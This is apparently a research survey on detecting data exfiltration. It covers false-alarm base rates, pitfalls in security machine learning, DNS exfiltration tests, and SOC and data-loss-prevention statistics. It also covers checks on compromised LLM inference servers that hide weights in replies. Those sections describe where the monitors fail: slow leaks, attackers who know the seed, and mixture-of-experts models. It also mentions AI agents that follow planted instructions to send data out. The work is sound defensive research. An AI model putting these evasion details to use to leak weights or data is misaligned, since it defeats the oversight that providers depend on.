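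Gates and Taylor disputed that attacks are rare. On one day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of its addresses. They made roughly 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. Published base rates for "attacks" therefore need careful reading, because they may include scans from outside. Such scans are extremely common, but they are not attempts to send data out, and their number doesn't indicate how often an agent tries to exfiltrate something.

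The DARPA data had by then become standard for training and testing anomaly detectors, despite its known faults. According to Gates and Taylor, Mahoney and Chan found in 2003 that some properties of the simulated traffic, such as the range of client addresses, varied much less than they do on real networks. A detector can exploit such a difference without learning anything useful about attacks. At ten false alarms a day, Mahoney and Chan's own detector, LERAD, detected 64% of attacks in the simulated data and 40% in traffic from their university. The second figure is rough because the university traffic contained only a few known attacks.

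Many researchers also tolerated high false positive rates. Gates and Taylor cite a detector that caught 99.9% of attacks in the DARPA data with a false positive rate of 14%. They could not tell whether the 14% referred to packets, sessions or something else. Whatever the unit, if one in 10,000 were an attack, the detector would raise about 1,400 false alarms for each true one. Gates and Taylor thought even 1% was too high for a working network, because it can mean thousands of alerts a day.

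By 2010, researchers had published many intrusion detectors based on machine learning, but organisations rarely used them on working networks. Machine learning had done much better at tasks such as recommending products, where a wrong guess does little harm. When an intrusion detector raises a false alarm, an analyst has to spend time investigating it.

### Ten mistakes in thirty papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) studied how common such problems were by checking 30 papers for ten mistakes. The papers came from ten years of the four leading security conferences and included work on intrusion detection and malware. Two reviewers judged each paper separately, and a third helped settle disputes. When a case was unclear, they decided in the paper's favour.

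Every paper had at least three of the ten mistakes. The most common was sampling bias, where the data doesn't represent the real problem, which affected 90% of the papers at least in part. Data snooping, where a detector is developed using information it wouldn't have in use, affected 73%. An example is training a detector on traffic from after the attacks it has to find. More than half of the papers had tested their systems only in the laboratory, used unsuitable measures of performance, or failed to consider properly how an attacker might respond to the detector. The papers discussed only 22% of their mistakes.

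Arp and colleagues found the base-rate fallacy fully present in only 10% of the papers. But when they surveyed the researchers who had written the papers, 77% of the 49 respondents agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and 92% said the same of laboratory-only tests. Fewer than half thought the base-rate fallacy was easy to avoid.

Arp and colleagues used Android malware to show how sampling bias can inflate a detector's score. They trained two existing types of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores, then repeated the test with malicious apps from Google's store.

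| Detector | Measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| DREBIN | Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS | Detection rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| OPSEQS | Accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

The web address of Google's store was one of the strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell where an app came from. The share of malware it missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%, but accuracy (the share of all apps it judged correctly) barely changed because ten out of eleven apps were harmless.

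A test of exfiltration detectors could easily go wrong in the same way. If the harmless traffic comes from an office and the researchers stage the thefts in a laboratory, a detector can score well by telling the two networks apart. Arp and colleagues describe a similar case in which most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of the internet and the detector learns those addresses. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors probably did much the same with synthetic agent sessions.

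The threshold can also fail to carry over. Researchers often choose it using the same test data on which they report results, which makes the trade-off between detections and false alarms look better than it will be in later use.

Researchers still need reminding of these points. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a guide from August 2026, repeats the list of ten and recommends reading it before designing an experiment. The guide considers this a better use of a week than extra tuning.

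### A test on stolen card numbers

Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017), in *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, tested an exfiltration detector on real traffic at a roughly realistic base rate. They looked for data hidden in domain lookups, as did Paxson and colleagues, who set an upper limit on what lookups can carry. They thought earlier research had concentrated on tunnels, which move a lot of data in both directions, and had neglected malware that sends out small items such as card numbers.

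The harmless traffic in the test was a week of lookups from servers run by the internet company Akamai, which served at least 100,000 users and handled an average of 35 million lookups an hour. The test also included traffic from two tunnelling tools and simulations of two real pieces of malware. One of these, FrameworkPOS, sent out the details of 56 million payment cards stolen from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014.

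For each domain, the detector collects the lookups from a recent period, six hours in the example settings, and calculates six features, such as the average length of the names and the share that are distinct. An anomaly detector trained on ordinary traffic then scores the domain. Nadler and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag no more than one harmless domain in 50,000. At that setting, it detected all four added cases.

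This is a very good result, and its precision is easy to calculate for other base rates. Take a million domains, and suppose that one in 10,000 is in use for exfiltration:

1. The number of real cases is 1,000,000 / 10,000 = 100. With a detection rate of 100%, all of them raise an alarm.
2. The other 999,900 domains are harmless. One in 50,000 of them raises an alarm, which makes 20 false alarms.
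3. Precision is 100 / (100 + 20) = 83%.

If only one domain in a million is used for exfiltration, the detector still raises 20 false alarms but only one true alarm, so its precision is 1 / (1 + 20), or 4.8%.

The 100% detection rate, however, comes from four cases. A detector that catches only 47% of attempts has a 5% chance of catching all four. With that detection rate, precision would be 70% at the higher base rate and 2.3% at the lower one.

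Real cases were rare in the test itself. The detector flagged 18 harmless domains in six days, so at a false-positive rate of one in 50,000 it classified about 900,000 domains. Four of those were real cases, so 4 of its 22 alarms were correct (18% precision). An analyst would have had three or four domains a day to check.

Nadler and colleagues wanted the system to block domains automatically, though, which makes each false alarm more serious. Most of the harmless domains it flagged belonged to services that use lookups to exchange data, such as antivirus software checking for known threats. They planned to have an expert find and approve these services first, after which the system would block any new domain it flagged. New false alarms fell quickly over the six days, which suggests the plan could work on a network whose services seldom change. On other networks, the system might block a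 new security product on its first day.

Automatic blocking has the advantage of speed, which a detection rate doesn't measure. *Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) criticises methods that analyse DNS lookups only afterwards, because a lot of data can leave before anyone identifies the attack. Two detectors with the same detection rate may therefore differ greatly in how much data they keep from leaving.

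Nadler and colleagues also rebuilt two earlier detectors and ran them on the full Akamai traffic. Both did much worse than their original papers had reported, even on the tunnels they were meant to find. For fairness, the researchers added a comparison on less than a tenth of the traffic. Researchers who rebuild a rival method may not make it work as well as it could, but the earlier tests had also used much smaller networks, and false alarms that are rare on a small network can be numerous on a large one.

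### From malware to agents

Nadler and colleagues' test is encouraging for one kind of theft, in which they assumed the thief would register a domain for the purpose and send it many distinct, encoded lookups, as the known malware had done. Their simulation of FrameworkPOS made about three lookups a second, or more than 60,000 in six hours. Stealing a single password would take far fewer lookups and so leave much less traffic to detect.

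An agent may send data to an ordinary domain, for example by posting a private log file to a public forum that many employees visit for legitimate reasons. A detector that judges whole domains would have to flag or accept all traffic to the forum, and either choice would misclassify some of it.

The DARPA evaluations, Nadler and colleagues' test and the research that Arp and colleagues reviewed all took place before companies had today's kind of AI agents. A company that wants to know how a detector will perform on its agents has to test it on their traffic. Harmless traffic is fairly easy to get, since the company can record its own agents at work. It should train the detector on earlier traffic and test it on later traffic, as Arp and colleagues recommend, so that the test includes changes that were not in the training data.

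For the other part, the company has to stage attempts. A detector would have to catch 59 out of 59 for the company to conclude with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of attempts, or 29 out of 29 to conclude that it catches at least 90%. These figures assume that the staged attempts are a random sample of the ones the company will face, which nobody can draw.

The best available substitute is a varied set of test attempts. The company can keep some kinds of attempt secret from the people who tune the detector, as Lincoln Laboratory did. The drop from 72% to 19% in 1999 shows how much a test without new attacks can overstate a detector's performance. Arp and colleagues also recommend testing against an attacker who knows how the detector works and looks for its weaknesses, which a fixed set of recorded attacks cannot do.

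The company needs a separate detection rate for each kind of attempt, because the average can be high even if the detector always misses one kind.

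## Experiments on detecting weights hidden in model output

A compromised inference server can leak weights by hiding them in normal-looking replies to a customer who is the thief or an accomplice. The same reply can be worded in different ways, so the server can encode data in its choice of words. This leak is hard to detect from network traffic because neither the volume nor the destination is unusual. An upload limit only slows the leak, so a defender has to examine the text itself to find it.

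### Looking for improbable text

In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Karvonen proposed using a small language model to flag outgoing text with high perplexity. If the model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Weights sent as raw characters would look like random tokens, with a probability of perhaps 1 in 50,000 each and a perplexity of 50,000. The small model needs little compute compared with the model it protects, and it can score replies after they are sent, so customers don't have to wait. Karvonen did not test the idea.

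A reader of *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* objected that natural-looking text can still carry hidden data, and suggested compressing the output instead. Text predictable enough to pass the filter is also predictable enough to compress, and a cap on the compressed size puts a hard limit on how much data can leave. A reply defended the filter for cases where the attacker controls only some of the machines. It added, without giving numbers, that text has less room for hidden data the more natural it has to look.

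Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues compressed text to 9% of its original size, so a rough estimate is that a terabyte of natural text holds at most about 90 gigabytes of information. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day could therefore leak up to 90 gigabytes a day past a good filter. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 11 days.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, tested whether cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, could detect servers that secretly ran a cheaper, less precise version of a model. They did not test it on stolen weights. Cross-entropy worked until they adjusted the cheaper model so that its average score matched the original's, and then detection fell almost to chance. A filter that only measures how natural text looks probably has the same weakness.

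### Repeating the request on a trusted machine

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed checking whether each reply is the one an uncompromised server would have sent. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program called a sampler picks one using random-looking numbers. These numbers come from a starting number called the seed, so the same request with the same seed should produce the same reply.

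The provider logs every request, reply and seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample from the log and calculates, for each position in a reply, which token an honest server would have picked after the preceding text. It uses the logged text instead of generating its own reply, because one different token near the start would change everything after it. This is also typically three to five times faster than generating the reply, because the verification server can process all positions at once.

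Outputs from uncompromised machines do not match perfectly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

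A model's calculations include billions of such additions. Their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many customers' requests the server is processing together. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, other customers' requests can also affect which parts a token uses. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are nearly tied.

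Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched, and that where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three candidates. They also cite an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one request 1,000 times on a large Qwen model. The model always took the most likely token, but the runs produced 80 different replies. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. The replies split at about 5% of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2% for a Llama model on the researchers' own machine.

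### A bound on what can leak

Rinberg and colleagues model the contest between attacker and checker as a game. The attacker controls the inference server, receives a random string of bits that stands in for the weights, and writes a reply. The checker, who knows the seed, flags the reply or lets it through. If the reply gets through, an outside accomplice tries to recover the string from it. They measure the checker's performance by how often it flags honest replies and how much better the accomplice does than guessing.

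The researchers then count the tokens that the checker would accept at each position. A position with A acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂(A) bits, so it can carry no information if only one token is acceptable and at most one bit if two are. Adding up these limits over a reply gives a maximum that holds for any hiding method, much as compression did for domain lookups in the work of Paxson and colleagues.

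As a simple estimate, the researchers suppose that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, which limits hidden data to about 0.02 bits per token. At four bytes of text per token, a terabyte of text is 250 billion tokens and could carry about 600 megabytes of hidden data. The estimate assumes that the attacker can't choose or predict the random numbers, and it could be too low if some prompts produce many more near-ties than usual.

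They also measured the limit on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Their checker scores how likely it is that rounding differences alone produced each token. It labels a token "dangerous" if the score is very low and the token was far down the model's ranking. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, the checker cut the information that could leak to less than 0.5% of the maximum, while flagging fewer than 0.01% of honest tokens. Longer prompts, up to 12,000 tokens, made the results only slightly worse.

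A limit of 0.5% means that a service sending a terabyte a day could leak at most 5 gigabytes a day. Rinberg and colleagues describe this as a 200-fold slowdown relative to an attacker who can fill the whole channel with stolen data. By that measure, a two-day theft would take more than a year. Compared with the 90 gigabytes a day that natural-looking text might hold, the slowdown is about 18-fold. Results from Brown and colleagues suggest that a thief could first compress the weights to between 20 and 125 gigabytes, which would take 4 to 25 days to leak at 5 gigabytes a day. Real leaks would probably be slower, because the limit assumes an accomplice who already has an exact copy of the model's probabilities.

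The false positive rate applies to single tokens, so the rate for whole replies is much higher. At 0.01%, an honest reply of 500 tokens has about a 5% chance of containing at least one flagged token if errors are independent. Rinberg and colleagues assume an average reply of 2 kilobytes, so a terabyte of output a day is 500 million replies. Checking one in 10,000 of them would still produce about 2,400 flagged replies a day. A single flag therefore isn't enough to raise an alarm, and the researchers let each provider decide how to combine flags. They thought no single rule could be right, since an attacker might spread a leak over one customer's replies, many customers' replies or everything from one chip.

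### An e-process in numbers

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine the evidence with an e-process. This is a running score that tends to grow only if mismatches are more common than in harmless traffic. A simplified version works like this:

1. The defender chooses an event, such as "the reply contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain", and measures how often harmless replies trigger it. Suppose the answer is 10%.
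2. The score starts at 1.
3. The defender multiplies the score by 2.8 after each reply that triggers the event and by 0.8 after each reply that doesn't.
4. The defender raises an alarm if the score reaches 200.

In harmless traffic, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the expected score never rises above its starting value. After ten typical harmless replies, one of which triggers the event, the score is 38% of what it was.

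Now suppose that a leak raises the share of replies that trigger the event to 30%. The first six replies might go as follows:

| Reply | Event? | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | No | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | No | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | Yes | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | No | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | Yes | 2.8 | 11.2 |

No single reply is proof, because one in ten harmless replies also triggers the event. But if 30% of replies trigger it, the score grows about 4.6-fold on average with every ten replies and passes 200 after about 35.

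*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such scores as a gambler's wealth. If many gamblers each start with $1 and play a fair game, their average wealth stays at $1. If more than one in 200 of them ever reached $200 and stopped there, those winners alone would push the average above $1, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching $200 is therefore at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, however long the game lasts. This is a case of Ville's inequality (1939). *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) explains the general form, in which a defender who will accept a false-alarm probability of α sets the alarm threshold at 1/α.

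Each reply's multiplier is 1 + λ(A − q), where q is the harmless rate, A is 1 if the reply triggers the event and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, which is 2 in the example. The defender can change λ before each reply, as long as the choice depends only on earlier replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raise λ when the event has been more common than expected and set it to zero when it hasn't.

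### Results on four models

Counting every mismatch would have been almost useless, because between 41% and 87% of harmless replies in the test contained at least one. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore also measured how far the expected token was ahead of the runner-up. Depending on the model, harmless mismatches occurred at roughly 10% to 40% of the positions where the two tokens were closest, but at fewer than 0.1% of those where they were furthest apart. The monitor keeps seven scores, each for mismatches above a different margin, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

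The researchers tested four open models against two attackers, one who couldn't see the seed and a stronger one who could. They drew 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each setting. The last column gives the result for the stronger attacker's fastest leak.

| Model | Harmless replies with a mismatch | Seed hidden: median replies before alarm | Seed known: streams that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
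| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. Against the stronger attacker, it worked on two models and failed almost completely on the other two, which were both mixture-of-experts models. Those models had more harmless mismatches at wide margins, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the failures to that design. Slower leaks were harder to catch even on the two models where the monitor worked. On Llama-3.2-3B, halving the leak's rate cut detection from 100% to 46%.

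A comparison test used the labels of Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. This fixed alarm went off in every harmless stream and in none of the weaker attacker's. With the seed known, it went off in most attack streams, but also in at least 98% of harmless ones. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed stopping at the first flag. Still, it shows why a provider needs some way to combine flags, because even at their false positive rate of 0.01%, a stream of 70,000 harmless tokens would contain about seven.

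The 1,000 streams all came from the same 250 replies, so the absence of false alarms doesn't establish a low false positive rate for a new service. The servers also handled one request at a time, whereas commercial servers combine many, and combining them is a major source of harmless mismatches. The reason to expect few false alarms is therefore the mathematics rather than this test.

The stronger attacker's undetected leak on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried 0.03 bits per token. Over 250 replies that is about 270 bytes, enough for 13 passwords of 20 bytes. Across a terabyte of text a day it would be nearly a gigabyte, so a terabyte of weights would take almost three years and a 20-gigabyte compressed copy about three weeks. (Both tested attacks also relied on information that some commercial services do not return to customers.)

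### Calibration on trusted traffic

Longer monitoring would not necessarily catch these slow leaks. The score can grow steadily only if the event is more common than the harmless rate the defender assumes, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues deliberately assume a high one. They measured the rate on 125 replies, then used an upper confidence bound to allow for chance in the sample. If none of the 125 triggers an event, they still assume that up to 5.6% of harmless replies might. A leak that triggers the event in 3% of replies could then go undetected indefinitely, and the total leaked would grow in proportion to traffic, faster than the square-root law would allow. Large providers could easily collect 12,500 calibration replies, and if none of those triggered an event, the assumed rate would fall to 0.06%.

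As with any anomaly detector, they also have to collect them before a leak starts.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that live traffic comes from the same model, hardware, software and mix of prompts as the trusted traffic used for calibration. If a harmless software update raised the event rate from 10% to 15%, a well-chosen bet would push the score past 200 after about 430 replies on average, causing a false alarm. A provider that checks 50,000 replies a day would reach that point in about 12 minutes on average.

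Hardware differences can also hide changes to a model's settings. Karvonen and colleagues could detect even small changes when the checker and server used the same type of chip and software. When they accepted several types of chip as normal, their standard measure missed the two smallest changes on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each deployment separately.

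### Trusting the checker

The attacker in these experiments controls the inference server but not the verification server. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can take over one might take over the other. They suggest running the verification server in isolation, perhaps with no network connection except at set times, and using a copy of the software from before any suspected break-in. The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so it is another target for theft. But it only has to send out its verdicts, so a very low upload limit is practical.

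The log also has to be complete and accurate. If an intruder can send a reply without logging it, or log a different reply from the one sent, the checker won't examine the text that was actually sent. The intruder must not be able to predict which replies the checker will sample, or to control the random numbers the sampler uses. Rinberg and colleagues say their guarantees weaken sharply if the intruder controls those numbers. The guarantees also don't cover leaks through timing and other side channels.

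### The cost of running requests again

Checking a small sample of replies can take little compute. If 1% of replies carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 is enough to include 100. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a provider would need only about one verification chip for every 200,000 that serve customers. This estimate covers the compute for getting altered replies into the sample, but the checker still has to recognise them. If the evidence in each reply is weak and only 1% of replies carry any, the event rate barely changes and the e-process needs far more data.

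A provider could instead try to eliminate harmless mismatches, so that a single mismatch would be strong evidence of tampering. Thinking Machines Lab published software in 2025 that gave identical results in 1,000 runs of one model. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the software reduced the amount of text a server could produce by about 61.5%, and the developers of the serving program SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing exact repeatability could slow every request in its batch, cutting output by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why providers mostly use the method for debugging and verification.

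Later systems try to give repeatable results with less slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) schedules requests so that most calculations can use the faster standard software. However, *Vosti* (2026) found mismatches in the repeatable modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, when it varied how requests were processed. It also presented a system designed and verified to avoid these mismatches. Detection would still need a trusted log and checker even if results were perfectly repeatable.

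Providers may find these checks easier to justify because they also catch ordinary faults. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and caused errors such as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts.

### False alarms over unlimited time

An ordinary test with a 1% false positive rate, repeated daily, has a 97% chance of raising at least one false alarm over a year. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising one, provided the traffic doesn't change. Half of that 1% allows for the score crossing 200 by chance, and the other half allows for an unlucky calibration sample.

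This solves part of the base-rate problem, because the number of false alarms no longer grows with the number of harmless replies. A provider that monitors 10,000 servers separately should expect at most 100 false alarms in total, however many replies each server sends. The earlier detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% per session raised 10,000 false alarms in one month.

Precision still depends on how rare compromised servers are. If one of the 10,000 servers is leaking and the monitor catches it, there could be 100 false alarms alongside that one true alarm, a precision of about 1%. Raising the alarm line from 200 to 20,000 cuts the chance of a false crossing by a factor of 100, and in the 30% example it delays the alarm only from about 35 replies to about 65. The provider would also need more calibration data to reduce the other half of the 1% false-alarm chance by the same factor.

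In practice, the 1% limit on false alarms applies only until the next update, because each recalibration starts a new monitor with its own 1% allowance. If the provider updates and recalibrates all 10,000 servers every week, it could get up to 100 false alarms a week. It could avoid many of these by monitoring groups of identical servers together, but a leak from one server would then be harder to detect among the normal replies from the others.

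## Measurements from live security operations and data loss prevention

Many large organisations send their security alarms to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors the network, triages alarms and responds to attacks. SOC records show how many alarms a working network produces and how few of them come from successful attacks. The records are weaker evidence about missed attacks, because a SOC can only record an attack that somebody eventually noticed.

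### Four years of alarms at a supercomputing centre

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million network alarms from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, covering 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The centre has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. The researchers compared the alarms with the security team's reports on successful attacks, 11 of which occurred in that period.

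For the 14.4 million alarms after December 2020, they also worked out the causes:

| Cause | Alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

About one alarm in 13,000 came from a successful attack. But those 1,114 alarms came from only three attacks, and one of them produced 1,101 alarms. The unknown group could include attacks that nobody found.

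Many of the harmless alarms had ordinary causes. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million, and most of another 2.6 million were notices that the monitoring software had failed to write its logs. One rule flags machines that start using an outside server for domain lookups, a possible sign of exfiltration. Joint projects with other organisations set off that rule about 29,000 times, or 50 times a day. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up as a test and never documented.

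Network alarms missed four of the 11 successful attacks, including both that leaked data or credentials. The thieves took only small amounts, such as login details and meeting notes. A user reported one of the thefts, and the other was discovered outside the network monitor. The attacks that raised alarms did so mostly because the intruder went on to scan other machines or guess passwords, which an agent that sends out one file does not do. Two thefts are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are the cases in the study most like the theft of a small secret.

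Even a conspicuous attack took hours to stop. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a database server at 3:42 a.m. and the first alarm came two minutes later, but an analyst did not recognise the attack and cut off the server until 7:11. Between the alarm and the response, a one-gigabit-per-second connection could have carried about 1.5 terabytes, enough for the weights of many frontier models.

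### Which rules lead to incidents

Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, studied about 130,000 detection rules that a security company, which NCC Group identifies as Fox-IT, used on hundreds of client networks. About 85% of the rules never raised an alarm. Just 672 rules (0.5%) raised 80% of all alarms, and analysts investigated alarms from only 89 of those 672.

Between 2009 and 2018, the rules raised 62.3 million alarms. Analysts judged 735,000 of them (1.2%) worth investigating and grouped these into 150,437 incidents. About 13,600 incidents carried some risk to the client, and 106 were successful hacks. The paper is inconsistent about how many incidents were false. The abstract gives 16%, but the paper's counts list only 69,471 incidents (46%) as true positives, including some that analysts had labelled "not interesting".

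Rules that the company wrote itself made up 3% of all its rules but contributed to 27% of the true incidents. This suggests that a company monitoring AI agents should write some rules for its own agents' work instead of relying on a purchased set. It should also expect alarms to arrive in bursts. Vermeer and colleagues sampled 50 of the 672 noisiest rules and found that 28% were usually quiet but raised up to thousands of alarms on some days. A team that can handle the average number of alarms may not be able to handle those days.

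*Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) reports newer figures from a commercial SOC. Over 390 days, the SOC recorded about 30 million alarms and 42 incidents for two of its customers, where an incident is a case in which at least one attack step had succeeded.

| Study | Alarms | Confirmed cases | Alarms per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020–2022 | 14.4 million | 3 successful attacks | 4.8 million |
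| Vermeer and colleagues, 2009–2018 | 62.3 million | 106 successful hacks | 590,000 |
| Teuwen and Zambon, from 2022 | 30 million | 42 incidents | 700,000 |

The studies define a case differently and cover all kinds of attack, so these ratios are not base rates for exfiltration.

Rules that look for known malicious domain names helped detect 32 of Teuwen and Zambon's 42 incidents, partly because the larger customer's sensors mainly monitored domain lookups. The SOC believed from its dealings with customers that it had missed nothing, but customers may not know about a quiet theft either.

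### Wrong alarms and correct alarms about harmless activity

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, most of them in the UK. The title comes from a lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement: "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". Survey respondents' figures varied. One reported one real threat in every 100 alarms investigated, and another reported 50 in every 200.

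The analysts distinguished between false alarms and what one of them called benign triggers. A false alarm reports a security event that did not happen. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off a rule that detects "drop table", a database command that attackers use. A benign trigger is a correct alarm about something the organisation has a legitimate reason to do or allow. For example, a rule may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that the company already knows about and needs for an old system. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

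In one of their examples, analysts noticed a large outgoing connection from a customer to another company that looked like exfiltration. They spent time investigating it before learning that the customer had recently bought the other company. The alarm had correctly detected the transfer, but the analysts could not have found the reason for it in the network traffic.

Both kinds of alarm lower precision, but they need different remedies. Rewriting the rule can fix an alarm caused by mistaking furniture for a database command. For a benign trigger, the analyst needs context, such as a list of approved transfers or a record of what the user asked an agent to do.

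Even if Yang and colleagues' SOC had removed every benign trigger they identified, it would still have had about 6,600 alarms for each alarm from a successful attack.

### Tuning and missed attacks

*Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 people from nine organisations who write or revise detection rules. The interviewees mostly judged rules by the number of alarms and false positives, and their organisations had almost no process for learning about missed attacks. Rule writers have more incentive to fix noisy rules, which waste analysts' time every day, than rules that miss attacks, which attract no attention. Tuning can therefore reduce the detection rate without anyone noticing.

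The Fox-IT records show a similar pattern. In-house rules involved in at least one false positive incident averaged 1.74 updates, compared with 0.88 for rules involved only in true incidents. Many updates after a false positive made the rule more specific, which can remove real detections along with false ones.

NIST's control on preventing exfiltration is a partial remedy because it requires organisations to run exfiltration tests at an interval they choose. The accompanying guidance suggests methods such as using DLP tools, comparing traffic with its expected volume and type, and disconnecting outside network connections when they aren't needed. The control doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Its tests are most useful if they include small transfers to ordinary destinations, which daily operations are least likely to reveal.

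### Data loss prevention in practice

The number of false alarms a DLP tool raises depends largely on how precisely its rules can describe the sensitive material. A typical payment card number has 16 digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this check. If a company sends 100,000 messages a month that each contain a random 16-digit order number, a rule that tests only the length and check digit will wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

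The company can do much better by comparing outgoing numbers with fingerprints of the card numbers it holds. If it holds one million, a random 16-digit number has only a one in 10 billion chance of matching. But a better fingerprint won't prevent benign triggers, where the rule flags a legitimate transfer, such as an employee sending a customer's card number to the company's payment processor.

A fingerprint of a whole document matches only an exact copy. A tool that fingerprints many overlapping passages can also recognise an edited version or a paragraph pasted into an email. Shorter passages let it detect smaller excerpts, but they also match standard text, such as legal disclaimers, that appears in many harmless documents.

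Free text is harder because a summary of a confidential merger plan may not share a single sentence with the plan, and AI agents routinely write summaries. A classifier that judges meaning can catch some of these, but it raises more false alarms. If a company's staff and agents send a million messages a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. A vendor's accuracy figure for such a product is of little use without knowing what share of the test messages were real leaks and where the harmless ones came from. The alarm counts from the SOCs can't replace this information because they come from intrusion detection, not DLP.

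DLP tools can usually run in a monitor-only mode, which records a suspicious transfer and lets it through, or in a blocking mode, which stops it. Starting in monitor-only mode lets a company count false alarms before they interrupt anyone's work. Fox-IT used a similar trial for some of its in-house intrusion rules, and 26% of the rules in its test environment never went into use. Some tools also have an intermediate mode, which asks the sender to confirm or justify the transfer. This can stop an honest mistake, but an agent following planted instructions may confirm the transfer.

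Monitor-only mode works only if someone acts on the alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the thieves' malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say turning it off was not unusual, because false alarms make most SOCs wary of automatic responses that could disrupt business.

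### Planted thefts among 5,500 employees

Another way to test detectors is to hide staged thefts in real activity. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a DARPA-funded test of this kind. Software on the computers of about 5,500 employees at an unnamed organisation recorded their logins, emails, file use and web browsing, at about 1,000 actions per person per day. Independent experts then wrote scenarios based on real insider cases and added matching actions to the records of suitable employees. The researchers building the detectors did not know the scenarios in advance.

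The unit of analysis was one employee's activity on one day, and about 0.08% of these user-days contained planted activity. In September 2012, there were 98 user-days with planted activity. In the main scenario, three employees worked together to steal intellectual property and start a rival company.

The table compares two detectors on the September data. One looked for any unusual combination of activities. The other looked for a pattern its designers had expected, in which an ambitious employee recruits colleagues to help steal from the company.

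| Highest-ranked days reviewed | Planted days found by general detector (AUROC 0.970) | Planted days found by specific detector (AUROC 0.806) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

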